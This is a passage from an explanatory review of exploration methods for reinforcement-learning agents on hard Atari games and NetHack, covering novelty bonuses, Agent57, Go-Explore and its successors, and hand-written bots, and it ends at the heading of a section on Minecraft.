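Most novelty bonuses also shrink as the agent revisits the same places. Once a corridor is familiar, the agent has no reason to go back through it, even if it leads to unexplored rooms. Ecoffet and colleagues had criticised this weakness in their paper *Go-Explore*. Badia and colleagues at DeepMind designed Never Give Up so that part of the bonus is restored at the start of each game.

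The agent keeps a memory that starts empty in each game. At each step it turns the screen into a list of numbers, using an inverse model like the one in the curiosity module, and compares this list with the most similar entries in the memory. The similarities add up to a kind of pseudo-count for the current game, and the bonus is roughly one over the square root of that count. A room the agent has seen a thousand times in earlier games therefore earns a bonus again the first time the agent enters it in a new game.

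RND provides a second measure of novelty, which covers the whole of training. It multiplies the bonus from the current game by a factor between 1 and 5. The factor falls towards 1 as the world becomes familiar but never goes lower, so it never reduces the bonus.

A permanent bonus would distract the agent from the score, so the network learns 32 policies at once. One ignores novelty and plays only for the score, and the others give novelty an increasing weight β, up to 0.3. The policies share most of the network, so the one that ignores novelty can use what the others learn by exploring. The researchers use that policy to measure performance.

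Never Give Up averaged 8,400 points on *Pitfall*, compared with 6,464 for the average human. According to Badia and colleagues, no earlier agent had achieved a positive score there without demonstrations, hand-made features or other special access to the game. Their agent visited 46 rooms per game on average and crossed 14 of them before it reached its first treasure, which an agent that stood still to avoid penalties could not have learned to do.

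A comparison in the same paper shows that the memory of the current game made the difference on *Pitfall*. The researchers also trained their base agent for the same 35 billion frames with RND alone, which rewards only long-term novelty. It averaged 10,400 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the same as Never Give Up, but −0.5 on *Pitfall*.

A simpler version without RND scored even higher on *Pitfall*, averaging 15,200, but its results varied widely between runs. Badia and colleagues suggest that many of the game's rooms look alike, so RND gives little reward for reaching a new one, while the on-screen clock looks new every second. The same version scored only 3,000 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no single measure of novelty suited both games.

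### Agent57 passes the human score in all 57 games

A month later, DeepMind announced an agent that beat the average human score in all 57 games of the standard set. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, built it by making three main changes to Never Give Up. Separate networks estimate future score and future novelty, so that large bonuses don't drown out small rewards. A controller picks one of the 32 policies for each game, favouring those that have recently scored well, which lets the agent explore a lot in *Montezuma's Revenge* and very little in games that don't need it. Training also uses stretches of play twice as long, which helps the agent connect an action with its later consequences.

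| Method | Frames | Continuous play | Rooms on the first level of *Montezuma* | *Montezuma*, average | *Montezuma*, best | *Pitfall*, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-counts | 100 million | 19 days | 15 | 3,439 | 6,600 | −156 (A3C, 200 million frames) |
| Prediction error | 2 billion | 1 year | – | 400 | – | 0 |
| RND | 2 billion | 1 year | Up to 24 | 8,152 | 17,500 | −3 |
| Never Give Up | 35 billion | 18 years | – | 10,400 | – | 8,400 |
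| Agent57 | At least 78 billion | 41 years | – | 9,352 | – | 18,756 |
| Average human | – | – | – | 4,753 | – | 6,464 |

The result showed that one learning method, with one set of settings and no demonstrations, could find and learn to repeat rewards in even the sparsest of these games. Badia and colleagues also tested an agent with a similar controller but no novelty bonus, which helps show where novelty was necessary. That agent passed the human score in 54 of the 57 games, falling short only in *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall* and *Private Eye*, which all have sparse rewards. MuZero, another DeepMind agent, had a higher average than Agent57 across the 57 games but scored zero on both *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall*.

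AI eventually reached a human score in these games, which fits verifier's law's prediction that AI will master tasks a program can check. The results fit less well with its other prediction, that tasks are easier for AI to learn when they are easier to check, because the games were equally checkable but differed greatly in difficulty. Agent57 passed the human score in 51 games within its first five billion frames, and in *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall* and *Private Eye* later. The last was *Skiing*, after 78 billion frames. *Skiing* is hard for a different reason: the penalty for missing a gate arrives only at the end of the run, so the agent has to work out which action caused it.

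Agent57 trained for 78 billion frames, about 390 times as many as DQN. This was practical only because researchers ran 256 copies of the game at once. Agent57 learned slowly even in easy games. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that it averaged 2,778 on *Asterix* after a billion frames, less than a third of the human score. MEME, a later agent described in the same paper, averaged 861,781 after 200 million. Agent57 therefore needed so many frames largely because of its design, not because of the games.

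"Above the human baseline" is also a modest standard. Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the human scores may understate what people can do, and that agents were still far from the best possible play in some games. Agent57's average on *Montezuma's Revenge* is about 13% of the 74,500 points that Salimans and Chen had reported two years earlier for an agent that learned from a demonstration. Its *Pitfall* average is about 17% of the maximum gain of 112,000 points. Both averages are the highest Agent57 reached at any point in training, and scores on both games varied a lot between runs.

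Agent57 played without sticky actions. Each game began with a random pause of up to 30 steps, but after that the same actions had the same effects, and the rooms never changed. Its success doesn't show that novelty bonuses would work in a game like *NetHack*, which creates a new world each time and where Küttler and colleagues tested RND the same year.

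## 2018–2026: Demonstrations, saved states and Go-Explore

In every game, an agent with a novelty bonus still has to play its way from the first room to the edge of the area it has explored. From 2018 on, several groups shortened that trip, some by giving the agent a recording of a human's game and others by letting it return directly to places it had already reached.

### Learning from a human's game

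In *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube* (2018), Yusuf Aytar and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent using videos that players had posted online. These videos don't include the player's joystick movements, and their colours, size and timing differ from what the agent sees. The researchers therefore trained a network to turn matching moments from different videos into similar lists of numbers. They then placed checkpoints along one video and rewarded the agent for reaching screens that resembled them, which replaced one distant reward with a series of nearby ones. The agent beat the average human in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall*, even when it never received the game's own score. Other researchers later used video to train agents on a much larger scale in *Minecraft*.

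Salimans and Chen used a single demonstration as a set of starting points. Their agent begins near the end of the human's game, in a state loaded from the recording, and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to score as well from there as the human did. Once it succeeds often enough, the starting point moves slightly earlier. This continues until the agent can play from the beginning. (Researchers have since started language models from partial solutions in much the same way.)

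The 40-step corridor, where one wrong action ends the attempt, shows why this helps. An agent acting at random succeeds about once in a trillion attempts from the entrance, but half the time if it starts one step from the end. Once it has learned that step, it starts two steps from the end, where only one choice is unfamiliar, so it again succeeds half the time.

If a single success is enough to learn each step, the agent needs about 80 attempts, with about 860 actions in total, compared with 2 trillion for the random agent. Doubling the corridor's length roughly quadruples the number of actions, which is the quadratic growth that Salimans and Chen found for their method.

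On *Montezuma's Revenge*, their agent scored 74,500 points, slightly more than the 71,500 in the demonstration. It could outscore the human because it trained on the score and could leave the recorded route. But a person had to find that route first, so the result is weak evidence about whether a program could find it alone.

### Detachment and derailment

Go-Explore, from Uber AI Labs, produces its own demonstrations. Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) announced it that November in *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, a month after random network distillation (RND). Its designers thought novelty bonuses had two weaknesses.

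The first problem, which they call detachment, is that the agent stops going back to a promising area. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes and explores half of the western one. By chance it then wanders into the eastern maze, where everything is new, and explores all of it. The unexplored half of the western maze is still worth visiting, but the path to it is now familiar and earns almost no bonus. The network may also have forgotten how to follow that path, because it has since been training on the eastern maze.

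Derailment means that the agent sets out for a distant place but its own exploratory actions stop it from getting there. If the place is 100 precise actions away and the agent makes a random mistake on 10% of its actions, it will arrive about once in 38,000 tries. Cutting the mistakes to 1% lets it arrive 37% of the time, but then it hardly explores when it gets there. An agent that mixes exploration into every step has to compromise between reaching distant places and exploring them.

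### How Go-Explore works

Go-Explore avoids both problems by keeping an archive of places it has reached and returning to one of them before it explores. It can't store every screen, so it groups similar ones into cells. In the simplest version, the program shrinks the screen to 11 by 8 pixels in eight shades of grey, and all screens that produce the same tiny picture belong to the same cell. For each cell, the archive holds one saved state of the game, the actions that led there and the score at that point. The program then repeats four steps:

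1. Choose a cell from the archive at random, with a preference for promising ones, such as those it found recently.
2. Return to that cell, usually by loading the saved state.
3. Explore from there with random actions, often repeating the previous one.
4. Add any new cells to the archive. If the program reached a known cell with a higher score or by a shorter route, replace the old entry.

This search uses no neural network. In the 40-step corridor, each step forward creates a new cell. Even if the program chose among its cells with equal probability and tried one action each time, it would reach the end after about 1,640 actions on average. The program needs no points before then, because each new cell gives it a better place to start.

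Loading a saved state is the fastest way to return to an earlier point in the game. In a game without randomness, the program can also replay its recorded actions, but Lehman and colleagues found that it solved the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* 45 times faster by loading. If the game includes randomness, a neural network can learn to play its way back.

The search produces a fixed list of actions, which fails as soon as anything happens differently. A second stage, which the researchers call robustification, therefore trains a neural network to cope with randomness. It uses Salimans and Chen's backward method, with routes from the search instead of the human's game. Lehman and colleagues found that training on one route was somewhat unreliable, so they trained on several at once.

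The trained network sometimes scores higher than its demonstrations. In one early run on *Pitfall*, the demonstrated route scored 22,505 points, and the network trained on it reached a best score of 64,616.

### The scores, version by version

People often mix up Go-Explore's results because it has several versions with very different scores. The first difference is how they define cells. Some versions used the shrunken screen, while others used domain knowledge, meaning features that a person chose for the particular game. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, these were the character's position, room, level and keys, which simple code read from the screen. The final network still received only the screen image as input.

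| Version | Cells | Way back to a cell | *Montezuma*, average | *Pitfall*, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, November 2018 | Shrunken screen | Load saved state | 35,410 | No reward found |
| Announcement, November 2018 | Domain knowledge | Load saved state | 469,209 | Over 21,000 |
| Preprint, 2019 | Shrunken screen | Load saved state | Over 43,000 | – |
| Preprint, 2019 | Domain knowledge | Load saved state | Over 650,000 | Almost 60,000 |
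| *Nature*, 2021 | Shrunken screen, adjusted to the game | Load saved state | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| *Nature*, 2021 | Domain knowledge | Load saved state | Over 1.7 million | 102,571 |
| *Nature*, 2021 (policy-based) | Domain knowledge | Neural network plays its way back | 97,728 | 20,093 |

Ecoffet and colleagues wrote both the preprint and the 2021 paper, *First return, then explore*. The 2021 version of Go-Explore with domain knowledge beat the human world record of 1.2 million points on *Montezuma's Revenge* and came close to the maximum of 112,000 on *Pitfall*.

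Domain knowledge made the 2021 score about 39 times higher on *Montezuma's Revenge* and 15 times higher on *Pitfall*. Many of *Pitfall*'s rooms look identical, so shrinking the screen image puts different rooms into one cell, and the program doesn't register a new one as new. In 2018, the version without domain knowledge found 22 rooms in *Pitfall* and no treasure.

By 2021 Go-Explore adjusted the size of the picture and the number of shades while it ran, so that recent screens fell into a useful number of cells. With this change, it scored slightly above the human average of 6,463 on *Pitfall* without any built-in information about the game's layout.

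The domain-knowledge features explain only part of the gain. *First return, then explore* cites another group's count-based agent that scored 12,240 on *Montezuma's Revenge* with the same features. Remembering places and returning to them evidently mattered a good deal too.

### The dispute over saved states

Lehman and colleagues received many messages after the announcement, and in December 2018 they addressed randomness, which they considered a key issue. Go-Explore had searched a game in which the same actions always had the same effects. The researchers had then tested the finished networks with random pauses at the start, but not with the sticky actions recommended in a 2017 proposal.

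The Go-Explore team agreed that the finished agent should be tested with randomness, and added the missing tests. With sticky actions, their existing networks' average score on *Montezuma's Revenge* fell from 35,410 to 19,540 without domain knowledge, and from 469,209 to 72,543 with it. After the team added sticky actions to the second stage of training, the averages recovered to 33,836 and 281,264. The earlier scores had depended partly on the game being predictable, but the retrained networks still beat the previous record by a wide margin.

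Go-Explore's developers defended using a predictable game during the search. They argued that robots often train in simulators, which can save states and run without randomness, and that how the program found the solution shouldn't matter if the final robot works reliably. They conceded that this doesn't hold for a learner without a simulator, which has to deal with randomness from the start. They had not tested Go-Explore under that condition, where RND still held the record, and they proposed separate benchmarks for the two cases.

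The policy-based version in the *Nature* paper is the fuller answer because it never loads a saved state. Instead, it trains a neural network to travel to a chosen cell, guided by intermediate goals along the best known route. The game has sticky actions throughout. On arrival, it explores with either random actions or the network, with equal probability. The network discovered more than four times as many new cells as random actions, because a skill it had learned at one obstacle often worked at the next.

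This version scored far above the average human on both games, so Go-Explore doesn't depend on loading saved states. However, the researchers tested it only with domain-knowledge cells, so the paper contains no version that uses neither saved states nor domain knowledge.

The same paper tested the idea outside Atari. A simulated robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf, in some cases behind a latched door, and received a reward only for success. PPO by itself received no reward in a billion frames. An agent with a novelty bonus based on the same cells as Go-Explore received none in two billion. Go-Explore found a way to put the object on each of the four shelves, and networks trained on those solutions succeeded in 99% of trials.

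*First return, then explore* makes a similar complaint about Agent57, which played without sticky actions. That gave Agent57 the advantage of a mostly predictable game, though it always started from the beginning. Go-Explore's finished network coped with sticky actions, but most versions relied on a different advantage, saved states, to find the route.

For a task to suit AI training, Karpathy says its environment must be resettable, meaning that the learner can start a new attempt. Loading a saved state is a much stronger kind of reset, because the learner can resume from any point it has reached. An Atari game allows both, while a physical robot usually allows neither easily. Two tasks with equally checkable results can therefore differ a lot in how hard it is for a learner to reach its first success.

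### Uncertainty-guided search

Google researchers removed the hand-made cells in May 2026. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) object that Go-Explore needs a hand-designed way of grouping screens and that it does its searching in a version of the game with no randomness. Latent Go-Explore had already learned the grouping automatically in 2023, but according to Mhammedi and Cohan, its inventors measured only how well it explored and didn't show that it could lead to a trained player.

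Their own method, Go-With-Uncertainty (GowU), runs 128 copies of the game in four groups of 32. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a round goes as follows:

1. Every copy plays 5 to 15 random steps, mostly repeating a single action. A copy that loses a life is out.
2. The program picks a winner from the surviving copies in a group. The highest score wins, and if several copies are level, the one with the most novel screen wins. RND supplies the measure of novelty.
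3. Each copy that is out restarts from the winner's current state, and the other survivors carry on from where they are.
4. If no copy survives, the whole group goes back one to three rounds and tries again.

After 10 to 20 rounds, every copy in the group moves to the winner's state. If a group's best score is lower than the overall leader's, the group restarts from the leader's position.

In the 40-step corridor, all 32 copies would choose the wrong action at the same step only about once in 4 billion times. The survivors then replace the others, so the next step starts with 32 copies again. The group would almost certainly reach the end within 1,280 actions. But the search also needs a way to favor useful directions. When Mhammedi and Cohan picked at random among the survivors, the search didn't finish even the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*.

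A second stage again trains a network backwards along the routes. Each training run uses ten routes from separate searches and cuts each route into up to ten segments, so the network can practise different parts of the game at once. The starting point moves back when the network matches the route's score in at least 20% of recent attempts, and forward when it doesn't. The network has to succeed in 95% of attempts that start at the beginning of the game.

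With sticky actions in both stages, the finished networks averaged 196,312 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* and 101,972 on *Pitfall*. Go-Explore's comparable scores without domain knowledge were 43,791 and 6,954. Finding a route has also become the smaller part of the work. One search on *Montezuma's Revenge* took 400 million frames (about 11 hours on 129 processors and one AI chip), while training a network took 15 to 20 billion.

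Mhammedi and Cohan describe these results as free of domain-specific knowledge, which is true of how the program recognises new places but otherwise slightly overstated. On *Pitfall*, a copy is eliminated as soon as it loses any points. This removes much of the game's deception, because a penalty ends one branch of the search instead of teaching an agent to stand still. The researchers also stopped *Pitfall*'s 20-minute clock during the search by writing to the console's memory, though the finished networks played with the clock running. *Montezuma's Revenge* needed its own special rule because of a bug.

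### The bug that pays for ever

During the search, GowU found a previously undocumented way to earn unlimited points in *Montezuma's Revenge*. It works in the middle room of each level, which contains a torch and a rolling skull. If the character jumps left from the rope on the right and touches the skull's platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points, as if the character had opened a door. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the player can fetch it, return to the rope and repeat the trick indefinitely without getting any further.

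GowU always gives priority to the copy with the highest score, so the bug would have trapped the whole search in one level. Mhammedi and Cohan wrote a detector for the bug. When a copy gains points, the detector compares a small patch of the screen with stored pictures of the middle room, then checks the last four frames for the jump. If both match, the program discards the copy.

The game has at least one other loophole, which was already well known. A player can stay in a treasure room and collect 1,000 points each time they repeat a particular sequence of actions. The researchers threw out any test game with 30 or more such rewards in a row.

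Mhammedi and Cohan did allow a third trick. Some of their best networks waited near the first room for its key to reappear instead of going to more distant keys. The two researchers count this as a feature of the game because some levels can't be finished without using that key more than once.

Wei's low-noise condition requires a game's score to closely track how well the player is doing. The score in *Montezuma's Revenge* seemed to meet this condition when the early agents could barely reach the first key, but a much better search found a place where the score did not track real progress. A task can therefore look more verifiable than it is until a learner becomes good enough to exploit the mismatch.

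### TopoExplore and discovered skills

*TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) keeps Go-Explore's archive and changes only how the program chooses a cell. Go-Explore gives a cell less weight the more often the program has chosen or encountered it. TopoExplore adds a bonus to cells that surround an unvisited area, because that area may be a room with an entrance somewhere along its edge. If repeated attempts from those cells all fail, the program treats the area as solid and drops the bonus.

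In a set of 189 small artificial worlds, TopoExplore found the goal in 167 and Go-Explore in 152. In 50 paired runs of 60 million frames on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the median score was 27,500 points for TopoExplore and 30,000 for Go-Explore, a difference well within chance. The search rarely surrounds a room in this game before entering it, and did so in only 7 of 100 runs of a version that looks for surrounded rooms.

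A version that also recognised doors and keys did slightly better than Go-Explore over 200 paired runs, with a median score of 36,000 against 31,400. Carlson found that most of the gain came from prioritising doors and keys, but he didn't test Go-Explore with the same information. All these runs loaded saved states, used domain-knowledge cells and searched a game that had no randomness. The scores are also for the best route in the archive, with no trained network, so they aren't comparable with GowU's final scores.

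Wayfarer, the agent in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, had none of this help. It played one game at a time for 200 million frames, always from the beginning and with sticky actions. An option is a short course of action that the agent can choose as if it were a single move. Wayfarer finds its own options by learning a few numbers that describe the screen and change slowly during play. For each number, it trains one option to raise it and another to lower it. Slow changes often mean that the agent has moved to a different part of the game world, so these options carry it further than random steps would.

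The options Wayfarer learned in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* also worked in rooms it had never seen, where they let it climb down ladders, use ropes and avoid skulls. Its median score was 5,108, just above the average human's 4,753. After the same number of frames, the median score was zero for Rainbow and 2,524 for DreamerV3, an agent that practises in a learned simulator. On *Pitfall*, Wayfarer learned options for crossing pools and holes, but its median score was still −2.5.

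| Method, 2026 | Loads saved states | Other help | Frames | *Montezuma* | *Pitfall* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GowU | Yes | Rules for lost lives, lost points and the bug; *Pitfall* clock stopped during the search | 4 to 6 billion for ten searches, then 15 to 20 billion | 196,312 (average) | 101,972 (average) |
| TopoExplore | Yes | Domain-knowledge cells, no randomness | 60 million | 27,500 (median, best route) | – |
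| TopoExplore with doors and keys | Yes | As above, plus recognition of doors and keys | 60 million | 36,000 (median, best route) | – |
| Wayfarer | No | None | 200 million | 5,108 (median) | −2.5 (median) |

Some agents have beaten the average human on both *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pitfall* with sticky actions and without saved states or demonstrations. Mhammedi and Cohan list scores of 9,429 and 7,821 for MEME, the successor to Agent57, and roughly 14,500 and 16,200 for BYOL-Hindsight, a 2023 method that rewards novelty. GowU's average scores are about 13 times BYOL-Hindsight's on *Montezuma's Revenge* and six times on *Pitfall*.

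## 2020–2021: NetHack and the competition won by hand-written bots

Go-Explore keeps a list of places so that it can return to them, which works well in a game whose rooms never change. But *NetHack* creates a new dungeon for each game, and a player who dies has to start again at the top of a new one. In 2020 researchers turned the game into a test for learning agents, and in a competition the following year, bots with hand-written rules easily beat those agents.

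### What makes *NetHack* hard

A *NetHack* player has to act on incomplete information. The screen shows only the parts of the current dungeon level that the character can see or has already found. Some doors and passages stay hidden until the character searches for them. The game has over 450 kinds of item and 580 kinds of monster, many of which rarely appear even over many games.

Küttler and colleagues use Medusa's Island, which the player has to get past on the way down, to show how much there is to know. The water around it rusts metal armour and wipes scrolls blank, and it may hide a kraken that drowns the character. A can of grease protects against all three, but a cursed can makes the character's hands greasy, so they drop their weapon. Medusa's gaze kills instantly, but a towel over the eyes blocks it and a mirror reflects it back at her. Human players often learn such things from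 the *NetHack* wiki. An agent that learns only from the score would have to reach the island many times to learn them, and each death there would send it back to the top of a new dungeon.

A win also takes tens of thousands of steps or more. *Dungeons and Data* (2022), which released a large collection of recorded games, puts *NetHack* games at 10 to 100 times the length of *StarCraft II* games. To survive even 50,000 steps half the time, a player can make a fatal mistake only about once every 72,000 steps.

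Küttler and colleagues considered Go-Explore unsuitable for *NetHack*, partly because it relies on returning to known places and partly because nobody knew how to decide which situations belong in the same cell. Their rules forbid loading saved games in tests but not in training, so a program could in principle search many dungeons and then train a network on the routes, but it would still need a way to tell which situations are alike. The researchers also doubted that novelty bonuses would be enough, because nearly everything in a new dungeon is new. Agents they trained only on the random network distillation bonus made no significant progress, even when the dungeon stayed the same.

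### The first learned agents

The NetHack Learning Environment runs the game with its rules unchanged. At each step the agent receives the map as a grid of symbols, along with the character's health and other statistics, the latest message and a list of possessions. The game runs fast enough that Küttler and colleagues could train each agent for a billion steps.

"The NetHack Learning Environment" defined seven tasks: reaching the stairs down, reaching them with the character's pet alongside, eating, collecting gold, uncovering the map, raising the in-game score, and finding the Oracle, who lives on one of levels five to nine. The paper reports results for neural networks trained on each task with a policy-gradient method, separately for a monk, a valkyrie, a wizard and a tourist.

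The agents found the stairs in 50% to 80% of games, depending on the character. They learned to kick in locked doors, even though a character that kicks a wall by mistake gets hurt and may die. On the score task, the averages ranged from 11 points for the tourist to 748 for the monk. The agents reached the Oracle in only one game, with a lucky valkyrie.

The score and Oracle tasks used the same game, network and amount of training, and differed only in the reward. A program can check either result. The monk trained on the score reached level 5.4 on average, deep enough to meet the Oracle in some games. The monk trained to find the Oracle averaged level 1.1. It would have earned 1,000 points for reaching the Oracle, but nothing for progress on the way. Rewarding the monk for each newly uncovered square of the map took it about as deep as the score did, so the network could evidently learn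 to descend if it received some reward along the way.

Küttler and colleagues also trained agents on a limited set of dungeons and tested them on new ones. Agents trained on few dungeons did well in training but badly in the test. The gap was small only with at least 1,000 training dungeons, which were too varied to memorise.

### The 2021 challenge

The NetHack Challenge ran from June to October 2021 as part of NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference. Entrants could train an agent or write its rules by hand. The announcement placed no restrictions on training, which entrants did on their own hardware. In the tests, agents could use all 113 keyboard actions and had to play every type of character, including weak ones such as the tourist.

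*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that 483 entrants registered and sent in 631 submissions. The organisers ranked agents by number of ascensions, then median score, then mean score. Finalists could submit three versions, and each played 4,096 games.

No agent ascended, so the median score decided the result. AutoAscend, a bot with no neural network, won with a median of 5,300 points, and hand-written bots also took second and third place. AutoAscend's median was nearly three times that of RAPH, the best entry in the track for neural networks, and its best single game scored about five times as high as RAPH's. The best neural entries still had medians almost five times that of the 2020 agents.

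The threefold gap understates the lead of hand-written bots over agents that learned everything, because people had also written much of RAPH by hand. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) puts the gap between hand-written and neural agents at more than fourfold. It names Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5, which came third in the neural track, as the best agent that relied fully on learning.

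| Agent | Place | Written by hand | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAscend | First overall | Everything | Nothing |
| RAPH | First in the neural track | When to use each skill; exploring, eating and managing items | Fighting |
| KakaoBrain | Second in the neural track | Grouping of the actions; extra rewards for five weak character types | Choice of every action |
| Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5 | Third in the neural track | Little beyond the form of the input | Choice of every action |

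### How AutoAscend decides what to do

AutoAscend records everything it has seen, including the layout of earlier levels, the items lying there and the contents of its bags. It uses this record to choose a strategy, such as exploring a level or fighting. In the *AutoAscend* code, each strategy consists of a condition for starting it and the behaviour that follows. Piterbarg and colleagues count eleven main strategies, with a central controller that selects which one runs at each step.

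More urgent strategies interrupt less urgent ones. If a monster appears while the bot is exploring, the fighting strategy takes over. If the character's health then gets too low, emergency healing replaces fighting. The bot goes back to exploring once the danger has passed.

In a fight, the bot considers 34 actions. It can move, strike, shoot or zap a wand in any of eight directions, and it can also wait or write "Elbereth" on the floor, a word that scares off many monsters. A formula scores each action, and the bot takes the one with the highest score. The team calculated damage with rules from the game's code and the wiki.

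Three rules govern food:

1. Eat fresh corpses that are safe to eat until the character is full.
2. If there are none, eat carried rations when the character is hungry.
3. As a last resort, pray when the character is about to faint, but only if at least 500 turns have passed since the last prayer.

The team reports that these rules improved results significantly, especially for characters that fight badly.

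AutoAscend also has many specific facts about the game written into its code. It never hits a floating eye at close range, because that can paralyse the attacker. It identifies unknown items from the prices shopkeepers quote, and it dips long swords into fountains to get the powerful sword Excalibur. A separate program solves Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in one branch of the dungeon. A learning agent would have to discover each of these by accident, and some of them help only thousands of steps later.

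### The bot that won in 2015

A hand-written bot, BotHack, had already won *NetHack* six years earlier, on 25 January 2015. The NetHack Wiki's *Bot* page lists it as the first bot to do so. The program improved as its author added knowledge, according to the project log in krajj7's *BotHack*. In April 2014 it ran around the first level until it starved. By December, with item identification and a Sokoban solver, it fairly regularly reached the castle far below, and in one game it got most of the way to the Amulet.

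BotHack first won without cheating after it adopted a strategy called pudding farming. In versions of *NetHack* from that time, a player could hit a black pudding with an iron weapon to split it in two and keep killing the copies. BotHack did this on a large scale to gain experience and items, which made the late fights much easier. The game's developers later changed it to stop pudding farming, and the 2021 challenge used a version with that change. According to Hambro and colleagues, no bot was known to have won that version.

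BotHack's win shows that a program can carry out the whole sequence of tasks in a real game. But the bot relied on a loophole that a person had found, and its author had spent most of a year supplying the rest of the plan.

### Score and ascension

The in-game score is a fairly dense reward, while ascension is an extremely sparse one. The organisers report in their results post on the NetHack Challenge website that no agent ascended in over half a million test games. If the agents had even a 1 in 170,000 chance of winning each game, they would have had about a 95% chance of at least one win.

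Scores don't measure progress towards a win very well. Hambro and colleagues give the minimum score for an ascension (a win) as 12,200 points, while the average in 20,000 winning human games was 6.98 million. About one in 20 of AutoAscend's valkyries scored over 30,000, and about one in 20 reached dungeon level 10, though usually not in the same game. So a game that ended about a fifth of the way down the dungeon can score more than twice the minimum for a win.

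The ranking also rewarded behaviour that could never lead to a win. Some bots stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed weak monsters, which protected their weakest characters and so raised the median. Others ended games at a certain score to save time for the remaining ones. Many characters starved, probably partly because a bot that doesn't explore runs out of food. In Wei's terms, the score can rank failed attempts, which ascension can't, but it is a much noisier measure.

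Exploration, in the sense of the earlier sections, also can't be the main reason AutoAscend failed to win, because its programmers had told it where to go and what to look for. Its typical game lasted about 28,000 actions, according to Piterbarg and colleagues' figures for nearly 110,000 games. If every action carried the same risk of ending the game, it would last 50,000 actions in 29% of games. However, AutoAscend took most of its actions near the top of the dungeon. To win, it would have had to survive much stronger monsters further down while completing a quest and collecting several special items. The challenge therefore tested whether an agent could keep making good decisions over a very long game as well as find reward.

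### Why the neural agents lost

The organisers think the main advantages of hand-written bots were the strategies, outside knowledge and reliable memory that programmers could give them. They add that rewards in *NetHack* are sparse or encourage the wrong behaviour, which makes it hard for a network to learn strategies by itself.

Deaths from eating rotten food provide some direct evidence that knowledge matters. They ended about 6% of games played by Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5, which had to learn what was safe to eat, and only about 0.5% of AutoAscend's games. But the fourth-best hand-written bot lost 5% of its games this way, so hand-written rules help only if they are good.

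RAPH partially tests the idea that neural agents lacked strategy. People wrote its rules for switching between skills, and its network only had to learn to fight. It beat the other neural entries, which fits that idea, but its median was only about a third of AutoAscend's. A hand-written plan was evidently not enough without good skills to carry it out. The two programs differed in too many ways for the comparison to show how much each difference mattered.

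Memory could plausibly explain why the hand-written bots won, though the competition didn't test this. AutoAscend records the useful items it passes. KakaoBrain's network could carry information from one step to the next, but it had to learn what was worth remembering. If the agent passes an item and needs it 5,000 steps later, the reward for remembering it comes very late.

Limits on computing power explain less. Entrants could train on any hardware they had. KakaoBrain used 16 data-centre graphics processors, while AutoAscend needed no training. The test machines were modest, and the first round allowed two hours for 512 games, or 14 seconds a game. That limit applied to both kinds of agent, and at least one of each kind seems to have ended games early.

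Short training may have mattered more. KakaoBrain trained each of its networks for 10 billion steps, which took a little over a day at the team's reported speed. That is ten times as many steps as the 2020 agents had, but only about half as many choices as Agent57 made while learning a single Atari game. More training might well have raised the neural agents' scores, but it would not have helped an agent rewarded only for ascending, which would have had no wins to learn from.

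Differences between the teams don't seem to explain why the hand-written bots won. The organisers found that many members of the best hand-written teams had extensive experience in machine learning. Both winning teams had originally meant to enter the neural track but switched because the hand-written rules improved faster. Networks later trained on recordings of AutoAscend's games also scored well below it, even though this training removes the need to find reward.

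## 2019–2022: The Minecraft diamond and learning from human video

In *Minecraft*, recordings of other players helped learning agents much more. From 2019 to 2021, researchers ran a yearly competition to train an agent that could mine a diamond, and gave every team the same large set of recorded human games to learn from. In 2022 OpenAI trained a network on about 70,000 hours of online video and then improved it with reinforcement learning. OpenAI also ran the reinforcement learning from random weights, with the same rewards, which shows fairly directly how much the training on video helped.

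### From an empty inventory to a diamond

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) timed how long proficient players took to reach several stages on the way to a diamond and a diamond pickaxe. Most of the counts below are medians, measured from the start of the game.

| Item | What the player does | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Hits a tree for three seconds | 60, once the player faces a tree |
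| Planks, crafting table | Turns logs into planks, and planks into a table | 970 |
| Sticks, wooden pickaxe | Makes sticks from planks, puts the table down and crafts the tool there | 1,390 |
| Cobblestone, stone pickaxe, furnace | Mines stone with the wooden pickaxe, then crafts at a table again | 2,790 for stone tools |
| Iron ore, ingots, iron pickaxe | Mines ore with the stone pickaxe, smelts it in the furnace, then crafts | – |
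| Diamond | Digs at the lowest depths, among lava and monsters | Often over 10,000 after the iron pickaxe |
| Diamond pickaxe | Combines three diamonds with two sticks | Over 24,000 |

A random player is very unlikely to get even a log. It has to hold the attack button for 60 actions in a row, which is like the 40-step corridor with 20 more steps. Baker and colleagues put its chance of doing so at (1/2)^60, or about one in 10^18. OpenAI later trained an agent for 16.8 billion frames. A random player standing in front of a tree for that many frames would have less than one chance in 50 million of getting a single log.

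Simpler controls make random success much more likely. If the agent chose an action once every four frames and the game repeated it in between, 15 attacks in a row would be enough, and a random player would manage that about once in 33,000 tries. Earlier researchers therefore simplified the controls before training. In the competitions, for example, an agent could craft an item with a single command, while a human player has to drag the ingredients into place with the mouse.

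Later items are hard mainly because of the steps that come before them. To make a wooden pickaxe, the player must craft a table, put it down, face it and give the right command. This happens only once per game, so even an agent that succeeds gets few examples to learn from. The item rewards can also be deceptive. Once the player has a wooden pickaxe, the quickest way to get cobblestone is to dig straight down, but this leaves the table behind, and the player needs a table again to make the stone pickaxe.

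### The MineRL competitions

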